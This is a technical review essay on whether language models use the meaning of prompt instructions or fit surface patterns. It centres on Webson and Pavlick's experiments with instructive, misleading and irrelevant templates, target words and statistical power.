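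Across all the kinds of fact that Kervadec and colleagues tested on OPT-1.3b, handwritten templates averaged 28.8%, AutoPrompt's averaged 46.1%, and templates made of freely adjusted vectors, which correspond to no words, averaged 58.0%. The AutoPrompt templates were also very unlike ordinary English. Their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, was about 30,000, against 400 for the handwritten ones. Kervadec and colleagues also cite two related findings. Deng and colleagues found in 2022 that forcing searched prompts to look more like language made them worse. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), by Daniel Khashabi and colleagues, showed that vector prompts can lie close to almost any chosen text and still work equally well, so the words nearest to an effective vector prompt need not describe what it does.

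These results strongly support the "fitted" half of the view, but the searches had a lot of data to fit. Kervadec and colleagues used 1,000 training examples for each kind of fact. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that search could produce prompts that recovered "facts" even from a network with random weights, which can't have known any. The prompts had picked up patterns in the training examples, such as which answers are common. Such patterns can raise scores considerably. In the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, more than half of the answers about native languages are French. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact scores 22.0% on that benchmark, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base with handwritten templates.

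Handwritten prompts benefit from the same effect. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, attribute most of masked models' apparent factual knowledge to prompts whose biases happen to suit the dataset. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that giving the answer the prompt itself favours most, whatever the question, gives nontrivial accuracy on standard benchmarks. The effect was stronger for prompts found by gradient search than for handwritten ones.

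Searched prompts lose their advantage when data is scarce. When Logan and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and similar methods 16 examples per label and kept RoBERTa's weights fixed, the resulting prompts did worse on average than handwritten ones. So a handwritten template provides something that a search can't find in so few examples. This might be the meaning of the sentence, or people writing natural English might automatically produce text that fits the model.

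It's also unclear how much we can learn from nonsense prompts about how a model uses real sentences. Kervadec and colleagues compared which internal units each type of prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. They suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural input. If so, a nonsense prompt could work purely as a fitted pattern while an ordinary sentence worked partly through its meaning. Kervadec and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Rakotonirina and colleagues, which found that some searched prompts work across a range of models and so don't depend on one.

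### What theory can derive

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, prove that a trained prompt can make it possible to solve a task that a simple classifier head can't. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates all text, meaning that a chain of hidden states produces the words, each state with its own fixed probabilities. The label depends on how likely each hidden state is, given the text. They also assume perfect pretraining, so the language model gives the exact probability of every word at a blank.

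Let $p(x)$ be the list of state probabilities given the text $x$, and let $W$ be the matrix of word probabilities, with one column per state. In simplified form, the model's prediction is then

$$G(x) = W\,p(x)$$

A linear head receives only $G(x)$ and must recover $p(x)$ from it. This is possible if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, meaning that no state's word probabilities are a linear combination of other states'. The columns cannot be independent if there are more states than words, which Wei, Xie and Ma expect in practice.

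A made-up example shows the problem. It has two words and three states, A, B and C, which produce the first word 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. The task is to decide whether A is at least twice as likely as B. In the first text, the states have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the answer is yes. In the second, they have probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the answer is no. The model gives the first word a probability of 0.58 in both cases, so no head can separate them. Adding a prompt that rules out state C changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.75 and 0.25 for the first text and leaves them at 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. The first word's probability is then 0.70 for the first text and 0.58 for the second, and a threshold of 0.63 separates them.

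The theorem generalises this. With a suitable prompt, only the states that matter to the task need linearly independent columns. Wei, Xie and Ma also trained BERT-like models on artificial text with a ten-word vocabulary. Prompt tuning outperformed head tuning at every number of hidden states they tried, from 4 to 30, and the advantage grew once there were more states than words in the vocabulary.

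In this theory, the prompt is a learned vector that filters the states. It need not correspond to any word, which suits the fitted-pattern view. However, a written description of the task could conceivably filter the states in the same way, so the theorem doesn't rule out the instruction view. The theorem shows that a good prompt exists, but not how many examples it takes to find one. It also assumes that the pretrained weights stay fixed, and Wei, Xie and Ma call the analysis of full fine-tuning a major open question.

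Malladi and colleagues took up that question a year later. They asked when fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method, which labels a new input according to its similarity to the training examples. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by their gradients, that is, by how far they would push the weights in the same direction:

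$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0), \nabla f(x';\theta_0) \rangle$$

Suppose that training changes the output almost linearly and leaves the gradients nearly as they were. One step of gradient descent on a training example $x_t$ then changes the output for any other input $x$ by about

$$-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x, x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\chi_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x_t$. This gives "soft matching" a precise meaning: each labelled example pulls the predictions for similar inputs towards its own label. A template affects the result through the gradients, and so through which inputs count as similar.

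The main assumption is that $\chi$ shrinks to zero as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide. For the cross-entropy loss, the value of $\chi$ at the correct word's score is that word's probability minus 1, so it is −0.27 when the probability is 0.73 and −0.01 when it is 0.99. Malladi and colleagues call a task "natural" if it meets this assumption, which means a large enough model would solve the prompted task without fine-tuning. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour on natural tasks, under some technical conditions on the network. A new, random classifier head can't meet the assumption, because it starts out wrong however good the pretrained network is.

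They tested this with RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with 16 and 64 examples per label. The kernel alone came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on 8. In a comparison on six tasks, the kernel fell up to 16 points short of fine-tuning when a classifier head was used, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Malladi and colleagues conclude that a "meaningful" prompt is crucial. But this comparison, like Le Scao and Rush's, changes the output layer as well as the text.

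Malladi and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to poorly fitting prompts. The template for sorting questions by type was just a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel scored 56.0%, while fine-tuning scored 80.3%. On MNLI and SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences makes the text ungrammatical. The theory also has a limited range. They cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel can describe the later stages of training with Adam, the usual optimiser, when each step uses many examples.

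The theory works least well on NLI. RoBERTa-base was much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI before fine-tuning, so these tasks should be good candidates for kernel behaviour, yet the kernel did poorly on them. On SNLI with 64 examples per label, it reached 65.5%, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. On RTE, where the pretrained model was near chance, the kernel reached 66.5%, close to fine-tuning's 68.9%. Malladi and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal and describe it as a deeper mystery about fine-tuning on entailment.

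## Does the wording of the instruction change how fast a model learns?

The evidence for both views doesn't compare a correct instruction with a wrong or irrelevant one while keeping the examples and target words the same. Webson and Pavlick made that comparison for NLI. They kept "yes" as the target word for entailment and "no" for non-entailment, wrote 31 templates before the evaluation began, and measured accuracy on RTE's validation set.

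### The templates and the models

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | `{premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"?` |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | `{premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"?` |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | `{premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis}` |
| Irrelevant | 5 | `{premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"?` |
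| Null | 6 | `{premise} {hypothesis}` |

The instructive templates describe NLI as one might to someone new to the task. Moderately misleading templates describe a task close to NLI, and extremely misleading ones describe an unrelated task. Four of the null templates put the blank before or between the two sentences, so only a masked language model can use them.

Some of the moderately misleading templates are closer to NLI than others. Webson and Pavlick checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. Between five and eight of the hypotheses could pass as summaries, depending on how strictly one judges. If every paraphrase and summary is also an entailment, correct answers to the paraphrase question would match 14 of the 30 NLI labels (47%). Correct answers to whether the hypothesis summarises the premise would match 18 to 21 (60% to 70%). A model could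 therefore follow the summary template and still score fairly well on NLI.

Webson and Pavlick tested ALBERT, the smallest model, and T5 LM-Adapted, a Google model that reads a text and writes an answer, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They also tested T0, the instruction-tuned version of the two larger T5 models, and T0++, an 11-billion-parameter T0 trained on more datasets. They fine-tuned the models with up to 3 billion parameters on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples, with four draws of examples for each number. Memory limits restricted the 11-billion-parameter models to 0 and 16 examples.

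Webson and Pavlick put 16 examples in GPT-3's input instead of fine-tuning the model, and cost and quotas limited them to one random seed. They used a different set of examples for each test case, so GPT-3 received far more than 16 over the whole test.

### Accuracy after a few examples

The table gives median accuracy in per cent, at 32 shots for the smaller models and 16 for the larger ones. The last column lists the template categories that did significantly worse than instructive templates. For the smaller models, the significance tests cover the whole range from 4 to 256 shots.

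| Model | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 | moderate, null |
| T5 770M | 60.5 | 60.3 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 57.2 | none |
| T5 3B | 62.3 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 | moderate, null |
| T0 3B | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 | extreme, null |
| T5 11B | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 | moderate, extreme, null |
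| T0 11B | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 | extreme, null |
| T0++ 11B | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 | moderate, null |
| GPT-3 175B | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 | null |

No model did significantly worse with irrelevant templates, such as a remark about zoning, than with instructive ones. ALBERT learned slightly faster with irrelevant templates at first, with a median of 63.0% after four examples against 58.3% for instructive ones. The result is clearest for T0 3B, whose medians for the two categories stayed within three points of each other from 4 to 128 examples and within one point from 8 examples on.

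Misleading templates did more harm, but not consistently. ALBERT and T5 3B learned more slowly when the template asked about a related task, while T0 learned more slowly when the task was unrelated. If models followed the template, we would expect the harm to depend on how far the described task is from NLI. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one category of misleading ones, but their table of tests shows no significant difference for T5 770M or GPT-3 in either misleading category.

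The tests also don't show which effects are larger. T0++ had a lower median with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, yet only the moderate category was significantly worse. The two categories had almost the same average score, but results for the extreme templates varied more, which makes a difference harder to establish.

Null templates have the lowest median in every row of the table, though Logan and colleagues got better results with them.

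The claim of "no practical difference" between instructive and irrelevant templates is too strong for the T5 models. With 128 examples, T5 3B had a median of 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones. With 16 examples, T5 11B averaged 68.0% with instructive templates and 63.7% with irrelevant ones, and GPT-3 averaged 64.7% and 62.6%. But T5 770M did four points better with irrelevant templates at 64 examples, so gaps of this size may be noise. The T5 3B gap also grew as examples were added, which is odd if the instructions were helping the model learn. The abstract of Webson and Pavlick's preprint said that models "learn just as fast" with many irrelevant or misleading prompts. The published version says they "can learn just as fast", which fits the results better.

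Webson and Pavlick describe T0 as "somewhat too robust". Instruction tuning made T0 more accurate than T5 and less dependent on the choice of template. That robustness is useful when the templates are different ways of asking the same question, but a model that uses its instructions should be less accurate when they are wrong. With 16 examples, T5 11B lost about seven points on average under moderately misleading templates, while T0 11B lost one. Under irrelevant templates, T5 lost four points and T0 lost almost none.

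The evidence for this is uneven. T0 11B lost six points under extremely misleading templates, nearly as many as T5 did. T0 may also have needed so few examples that 16 were enough under almost any template, and its robustness would then reflect its skill at the task more than how it reads the template. Its behaviour with no examples is a better test of how it reads.

### Quotation marks and question marks

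The irrelevant templates still partly resemble questions. To match the punctuation of the instructive templates, Webson and Pavlick put the hypothesis in quotation marks and added a question mark after it. The zoning template, for example, gives the premise, the remark about cities, and then the hypothesis as a quoted question. A person who skipped the remark might well think they were being asked whether the hypothesis is true.

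Webson and Pavlick tested the effect of these marks by removing them. Under irrelevant templates, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 3B fell substantially, and T0 3B's loss was significant at every number of shots. Under instructive templates, neither model's accuracy changed significantly. The wording therefore mattered once the punctuation was gone. Summaries of the paper usually leave this out, but it qualifies the main result. For ALBERT and T0, an irrelevant sentence works as well as an instruction only if something else in the template marks the hypothesis as a question.

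This still does not show that the models understood the instructions. "Are we justified in saying that" begins a question even without a question mark, while "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities" is a statement. The models may have responded to the grammatical form of the question rather than its meaning. A fairer test would remove the punctuation and compare an instruction with an irrelevant question of similar form.

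For T5 3B, by contrast, removing the marks did not affect results with irrelevant templates and improved results with instructive ones at 32 and 64 shots. Punctuation also can't fully explain the results of the models that do depend on it. Most moderately misleading templates have both kinds of mark and most extremely misleading ones have only question marks, but the ranking of the two categories varies across models.

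The null templates are further evidence that punctuation helps models learn. Models learned poorly from a template with only the hypothesis, a blank and the premise. When the same template included the quotation marks, question mark and other punctuation that Schick and Schütze use, models learned as well as they did from an instruction. This is consistent with the fitted-pattern view, since the marks don't describe a task but make "yes" or "no" a natural next word.

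### Accuracy with no examples

When a model is given no examples, the template and target words are its only guide to the task, but ALBERT, T5 and GPT-3 barely beat chance. GPT-3 matched the accuracy reported by Brown and colleagues only when given their exact published prompt, and it performed at chance with every other template.

The instruction-tuned models can do the task without examples. The next table shows the average accuracy for each category, with the accuracies of the worst and best templates in brackets.

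| Category | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.7 (62.1–71.5) | 75.7 (69.0–80.5) | 82.4 (77.3–86.6) |
| Moderately misleading | 65.3 (63.5–69.7) | 71.0 (66.8–72.6) | 73.1 (69.7–76.2) |
| Extremely misleading | 64.8 (56.7–69.7) | 61.4 (52.7–68.2) | 63.5 (48.4–77.6) |
| Irrelevant | 60.5 (55.2–67.5) | 63.1 (55.6–70.0) | 57.7 (48.0–72.2) |
| Null | 62.3 (60.3–64.3) | 63.9 (62.1–65.7) | 62.3 (60.3–64.3) |

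Only T0++ did significantly better with instructions than with every other category of template. T0 11B did significantly better with instructions than with every category except moderately misleading templates, and T0 3B did so only against null templates. (The paper lists identical null scores for T0 3B and T0++, so one model's scores are probably a copying error.) The effect of wording grew with model size and the number of training datasets, as expected if instruction tuning teaches models to read instructions.

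Webson and Pavlick point to two scores that seem too high. T0++ got 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, although a model that answered this question would score only 52.7%. T0++ also got 72% when the template remarked that Middle English had thankfully lost most of its inflections. They find it hard to imagine a person doing as well with that prompt.

Both scores are the best in their group. T0++ scored between 48.4% and 73.7% with the other extremely misleading templates, and between 48.0% and 67.2% with the other irrelevant ones. The proper instruction that the paper compares with the grammar question, "Are we justified in saying", was the worst of ten for T0++, at 77.3%. With the grammar question, T0++ scored almost five points below its average with proper instructions. The two scores prove that T0++ can perform NLI when given a template for something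 else, but they aren't typical of its results with wrong instructions.

T0++ may have followed the instruction in at least one case. A person asked "Is this French?" would answer "no" to every pair and score 47.3%. T0++ scored 48.4%, a difference of three examples. Its 69.7% under the summary template is also within the range that a person following that instruction might score.

The experiment's most favourable evidence for the instruction view comes from comparing results with no examples and with 16. With correct instructions, T0++ averaged 82.4% with no examples and 83.2% with 16. With irrelevant templates, it rose from 57.7% to 82.1%. As the instruction view predicts, T0++ did about as well with a correct instruction and no examples as with an irrelevant template and 16 examples. Webson and Pavlick may have missed much of this effect because they started most of their comparisons at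 four shots. For T0 3B, an average gap of five points at zero shots had disappeared after four examples.

Another possible explanation is that a few examples corrected a bias toward one answer without teaching the model anything about the task. Three of the irrelevant templates left T0++ within three points of 50%, about what a model scores if it gives the same answer, "yes" or "no", to nearly everything. The way Webson and Pavlick chose which version of each model to report also raised the fine-tuned scores.

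### How large a difference the experiment could have missed

RTE's validation set is small. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark the data comes from, lists 278 examples, and *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) lists 277. The reported accuracies fit 277, since 52.7% is 146 out of 277. One example therefore changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

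If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ randomly chosen examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{277}} \approx 0.026$$

for a true accuracy of 75%. The usual 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 80%.

Testing two templates on the same examples gives a more precise comparison, because only the examples on which one template succeeds and the other fails affect the result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only these examples. If they make up a share $q$ of the $n$ test examples, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{q/n}$, or 2.7 points when $q = 0.2$. A difference must then exceed about 5 points to be significant, and the true difference must be about 7.5 points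 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Card and colleagues estimated that, for models with an accuracy near 92%, the official RTE test set of 3,000 examples gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.23 points. The smallest difference that can be detected this reliably is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with 277 examples it would be about 4 points. It would be larger for weaker models, which disagree more often.

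The 72% score after the remark about Middle English is still more than six standard errors above 52.7%. The scores for the grammar question and the proper instruction differ by only one example, but their true accuracies could easily be five points apart.

Comparisons between whole categories are more precise because they average over many runs. For T0 3B at 32 shots, ten instructive templates with four draws each give 40 runs, and five irrelevant ones give 20. The averages are 76.3% and 76.2%, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 4.0 points. The standard error of the difference is then

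$$\sqrt{\frac{3.7^2}{40} + \frac{4.0^2}{20}} \approx 1.1$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of irrelevant templates to 2 points in favour of instructions. The same calculation for T5 11B at 16 shots gives 1 to 8 points in favour of instructions, before any correction for the number of comparisons. For GPT-3, with only 10 and 5 runs, it gives anything from 2 points against instructions to 6 or 7 in favour.

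Two points of accuracy matter here because Webson and Pavlick's claim is about speed, and learning curves are flat enough for a small gap in accuracy to equal a fair number of examples. T0 3B's median accuracy under instructions rose from 75.5% at 32 shots to 80.1% at 64 and 83.0% at 128. At those rates, two points correspond to about 14 extra examples between 32 and 64 shots, and about 44 between 64 and 128. The T0 result rules out a correct instruction greatly reducing the number of examples needed, but a modest reduction is still possible.

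These intervals are rough for two reasons. First, the runs aren't fully independent, because templates in the same draw share training examples and all runs share the same 277 test examples. Webson and Pavlick used tests for independent samples, which don't account for the shared draws. A test that matched runs by draw would remove the variation between draws and detect small differences better. Second, we learn less about irrelevant sentences in general from four runs of one template than we would from four different sentences, and there were only five sentences. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no difference, and they base their argument on the small size of the gaps. That argument is sound for T0 and ALBERT but not for T5 11B.

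Webson and Pavlick's method of choosing checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) biases the reported accuracy upward. They trained most models for 30 passes over the examples (20 for the largest), kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and reported that same accuracy. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. With 30 independent scores and a standard error of 2.6 points, it would overshoot by about 5 points on average. The real bias must be smaller, because successive checkpoints resemble one another and are tested on the same examples.

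The procedure was the same for every template, so it doesn't favour one category by design. It could still narrow the gaps between categories, because taking the maximum raises a template's score more when training is erratic. The procedure also used 277 further labelled examples to decide when to stop training a "four-shot" model. With only four labelled examples, the effect of wording might be larger or smaller. The zero-shot scores involve no training, so they don't have this problem.

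### Other tasks and later models

Webson and Pavlick repeated the comparison on Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset with three labels. The part they used has 1,000 test examples, more than RTE, which makes it a useful check on the RTE result. ALBERT needed hundreds of training examples to score well above chance (33%). With 256 training examples, its median accuracy was 46.3% for instructive templates and 47.0% for irrelevant ones. With 1,024, it was 55.6% for both.

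Webson and Pavlick's check on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the task is to say what a pronoun refers to, is much less useful. T0 averaged 62% with no examples, both when the template asked whether the pronoun meant a certain person and when it asked something absurd, such as whether the pronoun had married that person. But it got the same score, 66 correct out of 104, on five of the eight absurd templates. It probably answered "no" every time, which is a sensible answer to the absurd questions.

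The closest replication is *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Aly, Shi and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned T0 on 12 datasets covering eight tasks, with 32 examples per label and five runs each, training only a small set of added parameters. The average score was 62.8 with null templates, which contain no instruction text, 62.9 with random words, 64.0 with a general phrase such as "Given ..., the answer is ...", and 64.2 with handwritten instructions for the task. The general phrase did almost as well as the specific instructions, and leaving out the text lowered the average by only 1.4 points.

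That extends the main finding well beyond NLI, though Aly and colleagues did not test fluent irrelevant sentences or misleading ones. Their averages also combine datasets with very different results. The template hardly affected the sorting of spam or customer reviews, but it strongly affected RTE, the dataset behind Webson and Pavlick's main results. Aly and colleagues used their finding to build a method that reuses templates from T0's earlier training. For an NLI task, it might pick a template written for detecting paraphrases, which Webson and Pavlick would class as moderately misleading. The full method, which also selects the answer words automatically, beat a strong system with handwritten prompts by 2.1 points on average.

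Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, shows a similar pattern. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model under three templates. Before training, it averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with a long description of a user-assistant conversation, 24.2% with a short request to reason step by step, and 33.1% with the bare question. With a suitable set of training questions, all three reached about 40%. With a narrow set, the model trained under the poorly fitting conversation template ended with lower accuracy. The template thus determined the model's starting accuracy and how much training data it needed, even though its final accuracy could be the same. All three templates were legitimate, so this is evidence about how well a template fits the model, not about the effect of wrong instructions.

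Most other recent work leaves the weights fixed, which makes wording matter more. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts that varied grammar or vocabulary while largely preserving the meaning. Replacing "may" with "might" lowered the accuracy of OPT 30b, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 82% to 66% on film reviews. Instruction tuning reduced these differences on some datasets but didn't remove them. An accuracy gap between a good and a bad instruction is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model grasped the difference in meaning. Leidinger and colleagues also found that prompts closer to ordinary language, as measured by perplexity, did no better. This is evidence against the simplest form of the fitted-pattern view, which implies that familiar phrasing should work better.

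In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. A language model proposed prompts about tone, ritual or persona, a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, and the best remaining prompts became the basis for new variants. On seven benchmarks, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% with the selected prompts and 68.0% with prompts that an existing method had optimised for each task. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts roughly matched the best alternative. On one science benchmark, gibberish did as well as the fluent irrelevant prompts.

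These prompts were chosen by a search that used labelled data, unlike the sentences about zoning and Middle English. They also failed badly on other tasks. With a prompt found for medical questions, a model scored 14% on school mathematics, compared with 90% with the prompt found for that benchmark. More importantly, the task is clear from the benchmark questions themselves. An arithmetic word problem needs no instruction, whereas a pair of sentences without one could be a test of many different things. Batorski and colleagues don't include the question without a prompt in their main comparisons, so the selected prompts may help less than the figures suggest.

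Irrelevant text that was not chosen for its effect seems to make little difference to recent models. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that adding any one of ten personas and polite phrases changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The average effect of a persona was −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +0.3, which is much better evidence of "no practical difference" than a non-significant test. In the same paper, adding a rule about uncertainty to the instruction lowered accuracy on yes/no questions from 92.3% to 89.3%, so the content of the added text had some effect.

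*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate devices, compares the effects of irrelevant additions and missing information. Most of the nine models tested did about as well on instructions with distracting asides as on ordinary conversational ones. When instructions left out details, the success rate of OpenAI's Astra fell by 36.3 points. These models had no training examples to help them work out what the user wanted, whereas Webson and Pavlick's fine-tuned models had at least four.

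## Do the answer words matter more than the instruction?

Webson and Pavlick always used "yes" and "no" as the target words when they compared templates. In a second experiment, they combined their templates with 13 pairs of target words, which made about 400 prompts.

| Category | Words for entailment / non-entailment |
|---|---|
| Yes-no | yes/no |
| Similar in meaning | true/false, positive/negative, right/wrong, correct/incorrect, agree/disagree, good/bad |
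| Arbitrary | B/C, cat/dog, she/he |
| Reversed | no/yes, false/true, negative/positive |

In preliminary tests, Webson and Pavlick also tried first names as answer words, as Le Scao and Rush had done, and unrelated pairs such as "cake" and "piano". They found no consistent difference between these kinds of arbitrary words.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

ALBERT and T0 learned fastest with "yes" and "no", more slowly with words of similar meaning, and far more slowly with arbitrary or reversed words. Webson and Pavlick report that with ALBERT's best instructive template, "Are we justified in saying that", median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points higher with "yes"/"no" than with "no"/"yes". By contrast, ALBERT's medians for the five categories of template were within ten points of one another.

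The 22.2-point gap comes from one template and four training runs per pair of words. Picking the best template probably widened the gap, but the target words also mattered much more than the template when Webson and Pavlick pooled all the combinations. However, target words can be expected to have a larger effect even in a model that uses its instructions well, because new target words replace the output vectors that produce the scores, whereas a new template affects the scores only through the model's vector at the blank.

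Swapping "yes" and "no" is more informative than replacing them with "cat" and "dog", which are rare as answers to a question as well as meaningless. The swap keeps the same two words, so both versions are equally common and equally natural after a question mark. If pretraining had left no link between "yes" and entailment, ALBERT should have learned both versions at about the same speed. Pretraining may have linked "yes" to any two texts that seem to agree, rather than to entailment specifically. ALBERT barely beats chance before fine-tuning, so the link has little effect on its untrained answers, but it makes "yes" much easier to learn than "no" as the answer for entailment.

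Meaning can't explain all the differences between target words. Models learned much more slowly with "agree"/"disagree" and "good"/"bad" than with "yes"/"no", a change a person would hardly notice, and the gap closed only at 256 examples. The fitted-pattern view explains this result better, because "good" is an odd reply to "Are we justified in saying that…?" Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often lowered accuracy, although the hint specified which words to use. Capitalization also affected GPT-3's answers. On the same example, it often ranked "yes" above "no" but "No" above "Yes".

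### The wrong question with the right words

In their central comparison, Webson and Pavlick train T0 3B on an entailment task with two different prompts. The first asks whether the paragraph starts with "the" and uses "yes" and "no" as the labels. The second asks whether the hypothesis is true based on the previous passage, but uses "cat" and "dog" as the labels. T0 learned substantially faster with the first prompt. They conclude that the answer words override the prompt's overall meaning.

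A person who read the first prompt literally would find "yes" and "no" no more helpful than "cat" and "dog", and perhaps less, because the labels would keep contradicting the obvious answer. "Yes" should help only if the template asks the right question, but T0 benefited from it under the wrong question too. The word therefore seems to have helped through its association with matching texts rather than as an answer to the template's question.

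The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Before any fine-tuning, T0 3B already scored 69.7% with the question about "the", its joint best result among the misleading templates, and only 64.6% with the correct question. Part of the first prompt's lead therefore existed before fine-tuning. Webson and Pavlick claim only that such combinations "often" outperform correct questions with arbitrary words.

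With the correct question and "yes"/"no" as answers, T0 3B could classify 64.6% of the pairs correctly without seeing an example. To do equally well with "cat" and "dog", it only needed to learn which word replaced which, and one correctly labelled pair was enough to show that. Yet T0 struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. It evidently couldn't apply what it could already do to new answer words.

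That failure might be due more to the training method than to how T0 processes the question. A person can decide that "cat" will mean "yes", but gradient descent can only make many small changes to the weights until "cat" scores higher on the right examples. T0 could have represented the question correctly and still needed many examples to connect the answer to a new word.

### How people learn an arbitrary mapping

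Webson and Pavlick compare T0's slow progress with an experiment in which, they write, adults reached 60% accuracy in 18 trials on an arbitrary mapping. In the experiment, reported in *Universal and uniquely human factors in spontaneous number perception* (Ferrigno, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), people sorted pictures of dots by touching or pointing to a star or a diamond. One symbol stood for 8 to 12 dots and the other for 18 to 22. The experimenter showed one example of each, saying only "this goes here" and "that goes there", and then people learned from feedback.

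The 60% that Webson and Pavlick quote understates how well people did, because it was the pass mark for continuing, not a typical score. On the standard trials, adults from the United States averaged 92% and adults from the Tsimane' community in Bolivia averaged 90%. The 18 trials were the training session for the Tsimane', who were comfortable only with short experiments, while the US adults had 30 training trials.

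But the task was far easier than entailment. One set had about twice as many dots as the other, and two of the study's three monkeys learned to sort similar sets, though only after thousands of trials. People also had no description of the categories, while T0 had one in its template. The study shows that adults quickly attach an arbitrary symbol to a category they can already perceive, but not how many RTE pairs a person would need with "cat" and "dog" as answers. T0's score with "yes" and "no" is a better benchmark because it involves the same pairs and question.

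### Random labels in the model's input

In-context learning allows a different test, because an experimenter can change the labels of the examples without retraining the model. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 labelled examples and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels. Across 26 datasets, the random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

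Min and colleagues also replaced the labels with random English words, assigned at random, so the examples no longer showed which answers were possible. With the usual "direct" scoring, which measures how probable each label is given the input, accuracy or F1 fell 5 to 16 points below that with random but valid labels. The loss was at most 2 points with "channel" scoring, which measures how probable the input is given each label. The model doesn't have to produce a label in channel scoring, so it gains little from seeing the possible labels.

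Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the model draws on its pretraining to match inputs with labels. They suspect that instructions work the same way, and cite Webson and Pavlick's results as partial confirmation. If so, an instruction can get the model to do a task it has already learned but can't teach it a new one.

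*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) isolates the effect of the list of labels. The examples were short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" with the answer "dog" or "cat". When eight examples were labelled with a mix of five nonsense words, models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability on a new item and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. This drop is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems, since "always answer cat" is a reasonable rule to infer from eight such examples. The nonsense-word result shows that the words in the answer position strongly limit what a model outputs next, whatever those words mean.

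Two replies dispute Min and colleagues' claim that correct labels hardly matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a gap of as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels, for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset. The paper fits a straight line for each dataset,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of examples with correct labels. In its own set-up, with direct scoring and 17 classification datasets, the average slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309. At that rate, going from all-correct to half-correct labels costs about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and the low values mostly came from tasks that the model could hardly do even with correct labels.

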